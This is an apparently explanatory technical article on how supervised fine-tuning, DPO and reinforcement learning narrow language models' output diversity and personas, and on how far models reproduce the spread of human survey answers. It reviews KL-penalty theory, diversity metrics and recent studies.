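In practice, training also uses small samples. With four answers per prompt, a persona with a 1% share is absent from 96% of the groups. When training raises the probability of the sampled answers, the absent ones lose probability. The KL penalty is a poor safeguard against this because developers usually estimate it from the same samples. A persona that has nearly vanished rarely appears in them, so the penalty rarely restores it.

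Some developers leave out the penalty. With β = 0, every mixture of the highest-reward answers is equally good, so the objective gives no reason to keep more than one of them. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, observe that such models usually still stay fairly close to where they started, because training rarely runs to convergence. Stopping early therefore partly replaces the penalty, but developers haven't chosen how strong its effect is.

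Their toy experiment shows that training doesn't have to go past the optimum. A learner chose among 100 actions divided into four blocks, and the actions in two of those blocks earned a reward. With GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each sampled answer against the average of its group, the learner kept probability on both rewarded blocks at every positive β they tried.

The same learner collapsed onto one block under self-distillation, whatever the value of β. In this method, a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer. The copy gives higher probability to answers that resemble the one it has seen, which is usually a common one. The probabilities of two equally correct answers can therefore move further apart even at the optimum, so equal rewards don't preserve the starting ratio in every method that uses a model's own samples.

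### Does a KL penalty prevent collapse?

Under KL regularisation, the optimal model can still produce any answer that has a finite reward and some probability under the starting model, because π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) is then above zero. The title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper seems to contradict this standard result. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one model to write subtly wrong reasoning steps and another to catch them, and rely on a KL penalty and an entropy bonus to keep both from collapsing.

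The disagreement is mostly about what counts as collapse. The formal result only requires each answer to keep a probability above zero, while GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution multimodal if all the high-reward answers have *high* probability. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one of two answers that started equally likely more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. The less probable answer still meets the formal requirement, but in practice the model will never produce it.

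A probability above zero is a weak guarantee, because a language model's softmax function gives every token a positive probability with or without a KL penalty. The objective also barely penalises removing a persona with a small share. In the example with the 99.3:0.7 split, removing the weaker persona completely would lower the objective by only about 0.0001, and sampling error could easily be larger than that.

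The title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper overstates their mathematical result. The penalty preserves variety when β is large compared with the reward gaps, and their simulations include settings where both good options survive. In the summary of the later version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), they say more cautiously that common settings *tend* to produce concentrated targets. Whether those settings are common for personas depends on the size of the reward gaps between personas, which must be measured for each reward model.

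They also show that the target can be changed. Their method raises the reward of good but rare answers just enough to cancel the starting model's preference, so that all answers above a chosen quality have the same probability at the optimum. In the task with 1 and 2, many runs with this method learned to give both numbers about equally often. They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model on open-ended requests. Ordinary reinforcement learning hardly changed the average number of distinct answers per ten samples, which went from 4.01 to 3.96 or 3.88 depending on the algorithm, so a given training run may not come close to the severe collapse that the objective permits. One version of their method raised the average to 4.62.

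*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) instead attributes the narrowing under RLVR to the direction of the KL divergence. The usual penalty is the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π₀), which averages over the trained model's answers. The forward KL, KL(π₀ ‖ π), averages over the starting model's answers and becomes infinite if the trained model gives any of them zero probability. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that β and the size of the rewards matter more than the direction. Textbooks often call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering", an intuition they trace to fitting a simple shape, such as a single bell curve, to a target with several peaks. A flexible model can match such a target with either KL.

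They do derive a separate optimum for the forward penalty, βπ₀(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Applying both formulas to the two personas with a reward gap of 0.1 gives these splits:

| β | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73 : 27 | 71 : 29 |
| 0.02 | 99.3 : 0.7 | 91 : 9 |
| 0.001 | about 100 : 10⁻⁴¹ | 99.5 : 0.5 |

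The direction of the penalty makes almost no difference when the penalty is strong. When it is weak, both directions produce lopsided distributions, but a persona with a probability of 0.5% would still appear in one of every 200 conversations on average. GX-Chen and colleagues are right that a forward penalty doesn't guarantee balance, but the direction still deserves attention, as *The Choice of Divergence* argues.

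### How imitation narrows a model

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining rather than a reward, so its optimum matches the distribution of the example responses exactly. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) notes that this loss heavily penalises a model for dropping any kind of response that the examples contain.

But supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does not preserve personas that the examples leave out. The starting model is a factor in the reinforcement learning optimum but does not appear in the SFT optimum. If two personas start at 50:50 and 95% of the examples come from one of them, the SFT optimum is 95:5. Reinforcement learning at β = 0.1 would need a reward gap of about 0.29 to reach the same split. If all the examples come from one persona, the SFT optimum gives the other a probability of exactly zero, which a KL-penalised reward can never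 do. Thousands of examples written to one style guide could therefore narrow a model more than a later round of RLHF.

In practice SFT stops well short of its optimum, and the starting model still affects what it learns. The result also depends on the data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that models can start out less varied or more varied than the target, and that SFT can move them towards it in either case. A developer who wants a wide range of personas can therefore include that range in the training examples.

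Lambert also describes how SFT can erode old abilities more than reinforcement learning does, even though the SFT loss covers everything in the target. The target contains only the new examples, and fitting them can pull probability away from what the model could do before. Reinforcement learning adjusts answers that the model already produces, and it can raise the reward while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. If this also holds for personas, RLHF might change the Assistant's manner while doing less damage than SFT to characters that appear only on request.

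The two methods are hard to distinguish when developers choose the training examples by score. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that sampling answers, keeping the best and fine-tuning on them approximates the reward-weighted target. Supervised fine-tuning of text-davinci-002 on top-rated outputs therefore also selected for what raters liked.

The order of the stages also matters, because when reinforcement learning follows SFT, π₀ is the model that SFT has already narrowed. If SFT has reduced a persona from 30% to 0.1%, equal rewards will keep it at 0.1%. For it to become as likely as a single other persona that has the remaining 99.9%, its reward would need to be about 0.14 higher at β = 0.02. The model would also have to sample it often enough for the reward to have an effect.

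## Variety across repeated answers to the same prompt

In theory, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each cause most of the narrowing, depending on the examples, the reward gaps and β. To see which one does in practice, researchers save a version of the model after each stage of training, sample many answers to the same prompt from each version, and score how much the answers differ. This score, called output diversity, reflects variation within a persona as well as between personas, so a fall in it is only indirect evidence that the range of personas has narrowed. It does show the stage at which the answers become more alike.

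### Five scores

The simplest scores measure how varied the wording is. The answers "the cold wind" and "the cold nights" contain six words, four of them distinct, so the share of distinct words is 4/6, or 0.67. Researchers compute the same share for n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or tokens. Longer texts repeat themselves more, so *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* uses a corrected version. It divides the number of distinct n-grams by the average number of distinct items in T random draws from a vocabulary of size V, which is V[1 − (1 − 1/V)^T]. With a toy vocabulary of ten words, six draws give 4.7 distinct words on average, so the two answers score 0.85.

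Mean embedding distance is meant to measure how much answers differ in meaning. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and around 0 if the texts have nothing in common. The mean embedding distance is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers. For example, three answers form three pairs, and if their similarities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the average is 0.6 and the distance is 0.4.

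The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. It divides the table of similarities between K answers by K, finds the eigenvalues λ of the result, and computes exp(−Σ λ log λ). Four answers that form two identical pairs, with no similarity between the pairs, give two eigenvalues of 0.5 and a score of 2. Two answers with a similarity of 0.6 give eigenvalues of 0.8 and 0.2 and a score of 1.65. Because the Vendi score uses the same similarities as the earlier measure, agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation.

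Embeddings can place "Build the bypass" and "Don't build the bypass" close together because they share a topic and most of their words. Contradiction-based diversity uses a classifier that estimates whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The similarity of two answers is the probability of implication minus the probability of contradiction, averaged over both directions, and the score is again 1 minus the average similarity. If the classifier gives the bypass answers a 0.9 probability of contradiction and a zero probability of implication, they score 1.9. Two paraphrases with a 0.9 probability of implication score 0.1, and unrelated claims score about 1. The classifier was trained on single sentences, so for longer answers the researchers use a rather crude method, comparing first sentence with first sentence, second with second and so on.

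The fifth score compares a model with other models. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asks for one-word answers and calculates the answer-choice surprisal of each, which is −log₂ of its share among the other models' answers. A small correction to the counts keeps the score finite for an answer that no other model gave. Suppose the other models were asked to name a tree and gave "oak" 90 times, "pine" 9 times and "yew" once. "Oak" then scores 0.2 bits and "yew" 5.7. A model that gives "yew" every time has high surprisal but no variety, so Parikh also counts how many distinct answers each model gives.

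### The stage where variety disappears

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, which Robert Kirk and colleagues released in 2023, is an early source for the claim that RLHF reduces variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that, in their study, RLHF made a model's summaries less varied, both for one input and across inputs, but made no meaningful difference on instruction-following tasks. Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, so their result doesn't show how much variety the supervised stage had already removed.

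*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measures diversity after every stage in 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. It uses 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. The Think versions write out their reasoning before answering, and the Instruct versions answer directly. Both lines went through SFT, DPO and RLVR. Six RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in mean embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the tasks.

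| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think line's loss of variety happened during supervised fine-tuning. The 2.3 million examples used in that stage came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and the researchers think this narrow source explains why the loss was so large.

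The Instruct figure of −38% measures the change from the base model, but Instruct's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) started from the Think model, which had already been through SFT. That model had 38% of the base model's variety, and training on 2.2 million more examples from a wider range of sources raised this to 62%. The −38% therefore doesn't estimate what the same examples would do to a base model. DPO then reduced variety by 23 points, perhaps because the Instruct model had more variety left at that point than the Think model did.

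Reinforcement learning was not the main cause of the narrowing in these Olmo models. This is evidence against blaming reinforcement learning in general, but it doesn't rule out RLHF as a cause, because the reinforcement learning stage used verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. The models learned human-style preferences through DPO, which has the same optimum as RLHF. On some tasks, DPO removed about half of the base model's variety: 53% in Instruct's summaries of news articles and 48% in its answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A developer who used RLHF instead of DPO might see similar losses.

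Reinforcement learning also caused some losses that the averages don't show. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO restored 21% of the base model's variety to Instruct, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%.

The 93% for RL-Zero needs even more caution, because most of these models had barely changed, and a model that behaves much as it did before will naturally keep its variety. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. The clearest exception is a version trained longer on code, which solved 67% of the HumanEval programming tasks on the first attempt, far more than the base model. Its answers overall were about as varied as the base model's, with a mean distance of 0.44 against 0.41, but its working programs were more alike, with a mean distance of 0.07 against 0.12.

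RL-Zero also lost variety on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Mean embedding distance fell by about half in three of the six versions. The Vendi score hardly changed, from 2.2 to 2.0 or 2.1, even though it is calculated from the same similarities. It is hard to say which score to believe without reading the answers.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. On tasks with checkable answers, the researchers measured variety across all 16 answers and then across only the correct ones. On GSM8K, the mean distance across all answers fell from 0.172 for the base model to 0.078 for the final Instruct model, a drop of 0.094. Across correct answers, it fell from 0.135 to 0.074, a drop of 0.061, so about two thirds of the narrowing remained when wrong answers were excluded.

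The proportion varies greatly between tasks. The researchers calculated that real narrowing accounted for 83% of the fall on IFEval, where instructions set a format that a program can check, but less than 10% on HumanEval. The method is imperfect because it compares correct answers from different mixes of problems. A base model's correct answers come mostly from easier problems, while a fine-tuned model also solves harder ones.

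Answers sometimes became more varied in wording but less varied in meaning. On prompts for short stories, the final Think model's n-gram score rose from the base model's 0.23 to 0.80, while its mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and its Vendi score from 6.9 to 2.6. The researchers conclude that fine-tuned models say the same thing in more varied words. A judge model preferred the fine-tuned stories 97% of the time, so readers of a single story would notice the improvement but not the loss of variety.

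The n-gram score may also have risen because individual answers repeated themselves less. The score pools all 16 answers, so it falls when one answer repeats itself, as base models often do when they ramble. The correction for length doesn't help much. Sixteen stories of 700 words contain about 11,000 tokens, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 the formula expects about 95% of them to be distinct. Real text never comes close, because it has to reuse words like "the". The rise is also far from universal. On GSM8K, for example, the score fell from 0.45 to 0.32 for Think and 0.36 for Instruct.

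The most relevant task for personas is PRISM, where people talk with models about values and contested topics. Both final models lost 78% of their mean embedding distance on this task, but the contradiction score fell only from 1.09 to 1.04 for Think and to 0.95 for Instruct. Think's answers had become very similar as text, but on balance they still contradicted each other slightly. The model may still take different sides, or it may be incoherent, and the researchers say they can't tell which. If it does still take different sides, the embedding score greatly exaggerates the loss of viewpoints.

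### One-word answers from 105 models

Parikh measured variety without embeddings. He gave 105 models from more than twenty laboratories 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", asked for one-word answers, and ran each prompt eight times with no system prompt. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of all the answers. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, and hammer made up 95% for tools. Even for the open-ended prompt "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

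Word frequency alone does not explain these favourites. "Serendipity" ranks 113th in general frequency among the 122 words that the models picked. The favourite answer in a category got 63% of answers on average, compared with the 12% it would get if models chose among the words they gave in proportion to how often people write them.

Parikh used older psychological studies to check whether people agree as much as models do in 20 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of models' answers, compared with 36% of people's. Models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. For instance, only 31% of people gave oak as their first answer. The clearest exception was countries, where 66% of people named their own, the United States, and models almost never did.

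The comparison is approximate. The people listed as many examples as they could, and Parikh used only each person's first. They were also American students in about 2004, and a broader group would probably have varied more. Pooling eight answers from each of many models also differs from asking many people once, so Parikh repeated the comparison with one vote per model in the 14 categories that allowed it. The effective number of answers was then 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

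Parikh then tested saved versions of open models, sampling each prompt 20 times. Lower surprisal means answers closer to those of the 105 models.

| Surprisal, in bits | Base | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

The largest change came during supervised fine-tuning in all three models, and the variety of each model's own answers fell along with its surprisal. In Tülu 3, the later stages moved the model slightly away from the common answers. These results agree with *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, but the two studies aren't fully independent because both tested versions of Olmo 3 7B. These models were also trained with DPO and verifiable rewards, so the results don't test RLHF either.

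Part of the first step occurs because base models continue raw text and often don't answer the question, which raises their surprisal. This part isn't narrowing. To avoid the problem, Parikh measured the probabilities that each model assigned to about six popular answers per category. The base models already ranked the most popular one first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo, supervised fine-tuning left that figure at 68% but raised the average probability of the most popular answer, relative to the other candidates, from 0.44 to 0.58.

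That is roughly what the sceptic's sharpening hypothesis predicts, since the answers keep their order and the likely ones become likelier. "Serendipity" doesn't fit the hypothesis. The same base model never gave the word in 199 attempts, but after supervised fine-tuning it was the most common answer, at 14%. DPO reduced its share to 7% and reinforcement learning to 2%. Sharpening can't turn such a rare answer into the most common one, although the change from raw text to a chat format may have contributed to the rise. A persona with a taste for pretty words could explain the change, but so could copying from the training data. The word appears in 395 of the 2.15 million supervised examples, and in the tool-use examples a made-up random-word tool returns it more often than any other word.

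Later training can also widen the range of a model's answers. DeepSeek v3.2 was developed from v3-0324 through continued training and a new reinforcement learning recipe, without a new pretraining run. Its surprisal is 3.23 bits, twice that of v3-0324. The older model gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, while v3.2 did so in only 7. This suggests that more reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce variety.

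### Similarity thresholds and the "Artificial Hivemind"

The best-known claim that different models give similar answers relies on embeddings to measure similarity. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real users and sampled 50 answers to each. A single model's answers to a single request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Random pairs of answers, which mostly come from different requests, scored 0.1 to 0.2.

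Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that random pairs are the wrong comparison, because two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and a rough length whether or not the models have collapsed. They took answers that Jiang and colleagues supplied and looked at pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% were above 0.8, depending on the method for telling ideas apart. A similarity of 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers express the same idea.

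The effect remains under this stricter comparison. In the original study, pairs of answers to the same request exceeded the 0.8 threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Some of the original claims don't depend on a threshold. Jiang and colleagues had reported that metaphors about time fell into two groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to, and found a river in 90% of the original answers they obtained and weaving in 3%, so there was one dominant idea and a long list of rare ones. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried with newer models, so it makes the hivemind claim look stronger than most of the other topics would.

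People often use river metaphors too, and neither paper has human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some but suspected that language models had written most of them. Jiang and colleagues now describe the random pairs as only a reference for the scale, which concedes the main point. Neither paper compares models before and after fine-tuning, so the dispute is about how similar assistants are, not why.

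### Other distortions

Changing the temperature is the most obvious way to change a diversity score. The Olmo researchers sampled every model at 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. This lowered the base model's mean embedding distance by 11%, which is too little to matter compared with a loss of 62%. Testers may have no control over the temperature of commercial models. Parikh repeated his survey at temperature 0, which should make a model give the same answer every time, but 47 of the 105 models varied as much as before. Among the models that the change did affect, WizardLM-2 went from the fifth most unusual to the most conventional, so its originality came from how it was sampled.

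A fine-tuned model normally gets its prompt inside a chat template, while a base model gets raw text, so a difference in variety between them could come from the format as well as the weights. *The Price of Format* (Longfei Yun and colleagues, 2025) found that chat templates themselves reduce diversity. A fair test would run the fine-tuned model both with and without its template.

Written reasoning is part of the format too. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* tested the Think models with their reasoning suppressed. This made summaries more varied but made little difference on most other tasks. The final Think model's mean distance rose from 0.161 to 0.323 on summaries of Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.353, and from 0.091 to 0.220 on summaries of news articles. These scores contradict the paper's conclusion that suppressing reasoning restored no variety on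 any task. The summaries also got much worse, though, so a good part of the extra variety may be error. In a related result, Parikh found that turning reasoning off in 25 models that allow it raised their average surprisal from 1.54 to 2.10 bits.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can have large effects on the answers, so one prompt is not enough to characterise a model. When Parikh asked 44 models for "a gemstone", 30% of the answers were diamond. Asking for "a precious stone" raised that share to 88%. Asking for an unusual fruit gave three times as many different fruits as asking for a fruit, but 44% of the answers were durian. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, an embedding-based measure of how many directions the pooled answers varied in rose from 44 to 120. The share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the effective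 number of ideas didn't rise significantly.

Answer length affects embedding scores as well as n-gram scores. In a pilot, an embedding score made Baidu's Ernie 4.5 look like the most original model in Parikh's survey, but the difference came mostly from long-windedness and formatting. When answers were limited to one word, Ernie was in the more conventional half. The Olmo researchers dismiss length as an explanation because tasks with equally long answers had very different scores. But this comparison between tasks doesn't rule out that a base model and its fine-tuned version give answers of different lengths on the same task, and that this affects their scores.

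The number of samples limits how much variety these scores can show. The Vendi score of 16 answers can't exceed 16, and a persona that appears in 1% of answers will be missing from 85% of batches of that size. Twenty answers can show at most log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, of entropy. The Tülu 3 base model that Parikh tested scored 3.9, so its true entropy was probably higher, and fine-tuning probably removed more entropy than the scores suggest. Mean embedding distance doesn't have this bias, but rare answers barely change it. If 99% of answers are identical and the other 1% are completely unlike them, the average distance is only about 0.02.

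### Models that vary too much

When the aim is to match a population, a model's answers can vary too much as well as too little, so most of this research is wrong in that case to treat more variety as better. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures both errors with the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same. Suppose 80% of people answer "blue" and 20% answer "red". Two people's answers then match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If a model gives each answer half the time, two of its answers match with probability 0.50. Dividing the model's probability by the people's gives a ratio of 0.74. A ratio below 1 means the model's answers vary too much, and a ratio above 1 means they vary too little.

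The paper also explains why imperfect training can err in either direction. Let p be the target probability of each answer, q the trained model's, and b the average error in q over many training runs. Then

E[Σ q²] = Σ p² + Var(q) + Σ b² + 2 Σ pb

where Var(q) is the variance of q across runs, summed over the answers. The variance and the squared error can only make answers coincide more often. The last term can be negative, and it is when a model underrates popular answers. In the example, b is −0.3 for "blue" and +0.3 for "red". If every run gives the same result, the variance is zero and the sum is 0.68 + 0.18 − 0.36 = 0.50.

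Supervised fine-tuning reduces the divergence KL(p ‖ q), and the gap between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of that divergence. With enough examples from the target population and a model able to fit them, the model's answers must therefore be about as varied as the population's.

In an experiment with real programs, four small instruction-tuned models each wrote 32 solutions to each of about 2,600 coding problems. The researchers compared the structure of these programs with that of human solutions, using average similarity instead of exact matches. The median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with two Qwen models too varied and two Gemma models not varied enough. The extra variety in the Qwen programs may partly be error, because the human solutions had all passed their tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Fine-tuning on the human solutions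 moved all four ratios towards 1. On opinion surveys, three of the same four models had too little variety before fine-tuning.

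## How much of human variety a model can reproduce

A model's answers can vary more or less than people's. A diversity score alone can't show which, because it doesn't measure how much people vary. In surveys, thousands of people answer the same fixed questions, so researchers can compare the spread of a model's answers with the spread in a population.

The best-known early comparison, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), found that base models matched the distribution of American survey answers more closely than models trained on human feedback did. The feedback-trained models leaned left of the public and reflected some groups poorly, such as people over 65. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group did not fix this.

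### Three ways to measure the gap

Suppose 100 people rate their confidence in the government from 1 (none) to 4 (a great deal), and two models each answer the same question 100 times. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Dispersion ratio | Total variation distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A | 0 | 10 | 70 | 20 | 0.54 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
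| Model B | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The dispersion ratio is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of people's answers. Here the standard deviation is 0.54 for Model A and 1.0 for people, so the ratio is 0.54. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in each option's share, which for Model A is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.4. It equals the smallest share of the model's answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match.

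Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far those answers would have to move. It is the sum of the absolute differences between the cumulative shares. The shares of people at or below options 1, 2 and 3 are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and Model A's are 0, 0.1 and 0.8, so the distance is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5, or an average of half a step per answer.

Model B's answers have exactly the same spread as human answers, but the opinions are reversed. The dispersion ratio doesn't detect the reversal, and total variation distance is the same for both models. Only Wasserstein distance shows that Model B is further from human opinion.

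### From base model to assistant on the World Values Survey

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave models profiles of World Values Survey respondents from twelve countries. Each profile described the person's age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and general values in about 60 words. The model then answered one of six survey questions as that person, for 10,000 pairs of person and question. Four of the models, the Llama 3.1 70B base model and the three Tulu 3 versions built on it, are successive stages of the same training.

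| Stage | Dispersion ratio | Five Western countries | Seven other countries | Exact matches | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 50.3% | 0.52 |
| SFT | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 51.2% | 0.71 |
| DPO | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 49.7% | 0.69 |
| RLVR | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 50.6% | 0.69 |

The base model's answers varied more than people's. Supervised fine-tuning halved the spread of the model's answers, and DPO and RLVR then changed it little. The confidence intervals for these three stages overlap heavily. The variety of the Olmo models' answers followed the same pattern, and their training also included no RLHF.

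A good part of the base model's spread is probably noise rather than accurate prediction of each person's beliefs. Ignoring the profiles and always giving each question's most common answer would match 52.6% of the real answers, which is better than any of the four models. The base model's misses were also larger than those of the later stages.

A dispersion ratio of 1 may also not be the right target in this test. Ziaei always took the model's most probable answer, so its answers to a question could vary only with the profile, but real people with the same profile also disagree with each other. Ziaei estimates that a model that perfectly predicted the average answer of people with each profile would have a dispersion ratio of about 0.31. By that standard, a ratio of 0.59 is not too low overall.

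Sampling from the model's full probabilities should bring back any variety hidden by decoding at temperature 0. Ziaei tested this on two models further trained on survey answers with DPO. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1.0 changed 3.7% of the Tulu model's answers and moved its ratio from 0.50 to 0.51. The ratio for a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, rose from 0.62 to 0.65, but its Wasserstein distance didn't improve. Both models must therefore put most of their probability on a single answer for each profile. Ziaei didn't repeat the test on the ordinary Tulu stages or try temperatures above 1.0.

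In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) found a similar result for the opinions that seven ordinary chat models expressed on 100 open-ended questions. Neither a higher temperature nor an instruction to consider diverse perspectives increased diversity much. A one-sentence prompt giving the model an occupation raised diversity 2.5 times as much as the best of these methods, and adding age, race and location often gave no further gain. Yao had no human answers for comparison, so it is unclear whether these gains made the models more realistic.

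The differences between countries are better evidence of harmful narrowing. In the base model, the ratio was similar for Western and other countries, but a large gap opened at the supervised stage. In the Tulu model with extra survey training, the ratio was 0.87 for Britain, 0.16 for Ethiopia and 0.11 for Nigeria. A perfect predictor would have a ratio of 0.38 in Ethiopia and 0.31 in Nigeria, so the model failed to reproduce differences that the profiles contain. Ziaei suspects that these populations are rarer in the training data, but didn't measure this. The gap was small or absent in the Qwen models, so post-training doesn't always cause it.

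One question asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. The survey-trained Tulu model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents, and GPT-4o's answers did not vary either. The average human answer in Kenya was 3.44. The Assistant's own values may have overridden the role, but sharpening alone would have the same effect, because 1 is also the most common human answer.

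### Training on human answers

Survey training narrowed the Tulu model further, from 0.64 to 0.50, even though the training data came from real people. The training method affects how much a model narrows. In another experiment, Ziaei used reinforcement learning on Qwen 3.5 9B and rewarded each answer according to how common it was among people in the same country. The dispersion ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.21. A model maximises this reward by always giving the most popular answer, so the fall is expected.

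Training a model on human answers generally works better. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), fine-tuning on earlier surveys raised the average variance of a model's answers from 0.06 to 0.09, compared with 0.10 for people. The full distributions still differed detectably from the human ones on nearly all of the 22 questions. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning on human responses made the model's responses closer to human ones in length and variation in all four evaluations, while prompting and DPO had smaller or less consistent effects. Ziaei's supervised run on Qwen was an exception and lowered the ratio slightly, to 0.68. Overall, these results fit the earlier argument that supervised fine-tuning narrows a model when its examples are narrow.

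### Answering as a person or describing a population

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways a model can reproduce a population's distribution of answers, using three pairs of base and post-trained models. In emulation, the model answers as one person at a time, and the distribution is calculated from many such answers. In estimation, the model directly states what percentage of people would choose each option.

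The study used 59 questions on economic issues from a Pew Research Center survey of Americans. The models were asked to reproduce the answers of the whole public and of six groups, such as Republicans, Protestants and people with high incomes. For emulation, each model wrote 100 free-text answers per question, and another language model matched these to the survey's four options. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers, so a lower number means a closer match.

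| Pair | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.35 |

Base models were better at emulation in every pair, even though the researchers sampled the post-trained models at a temperature of 1.5 to encourage variety. The post-trained models were generally better at estimation, though in the 7B pair the two models were about equal, with the base model slightly ahead on total variation distance.

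However, doing better than a post-trained model is a low standard. Giving each of the four options 25% would have a Wasserstein distance of 0.58, and the base models' emulation nearly always did better than that. On total variation distance, it did better than the even split in only 11 of 21 comparisons. The base models tended to put their answers near the right options but get the shares wrong.

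The estimation results show that post-training leaves much of the model's knowledge about public opinion intact. The post-trained Olmo 32B's estimates of how people's answers were distributed were more accurate than the distribution produced by sampling answers from its base model. A researcher can therefore recover some variety by asking the model for a distribution and drawing answers from it. When Ziaei did this with GPT-4o, the spread of answers to the wife-beating question rose from zero to almost exactly the human level. But on the importance of family, where nearly all people agree, the model's answers became twice as varied as people's.

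Grief-Albert and colleagues also measured how much the six groups differed from each other, by calculating the total variation distance for each of the 15 pairs of groups and comparing it with the human figure. In the base models, the groups differed about 70% as much as real ones do. After post-training, they differed about twice as much as real ones. The base models also matched the human ranking of the pairs by similarity somewhat better than the post-trained models did.

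Either stereotyping or sharpening could cause a twofold exaggeration. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another agree with a statement, a distance of 0.2. Sharpening both distributions with α = 2 changes the shares to 69% and 31% and nearly doubles the distance, to 0.38. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that the post-trained model may be an Assistant playing a Republican, rather than a Republican, which would fit the persona selection model. They leave open whether a loss of entropy alone explains the results equally well.

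### Where people disagree

The effect of post-training also depends on how divided people are on a question. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of human answers, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and gambles. A model scores 100 if it matches the human distribution perfectly and 0 if it does no better than giving every option an equal share. Across 13 pairs of models, instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at about 80% of the maximum entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is a split of about 76:24. On more divided questions, the tuned models did worse than their base versions.

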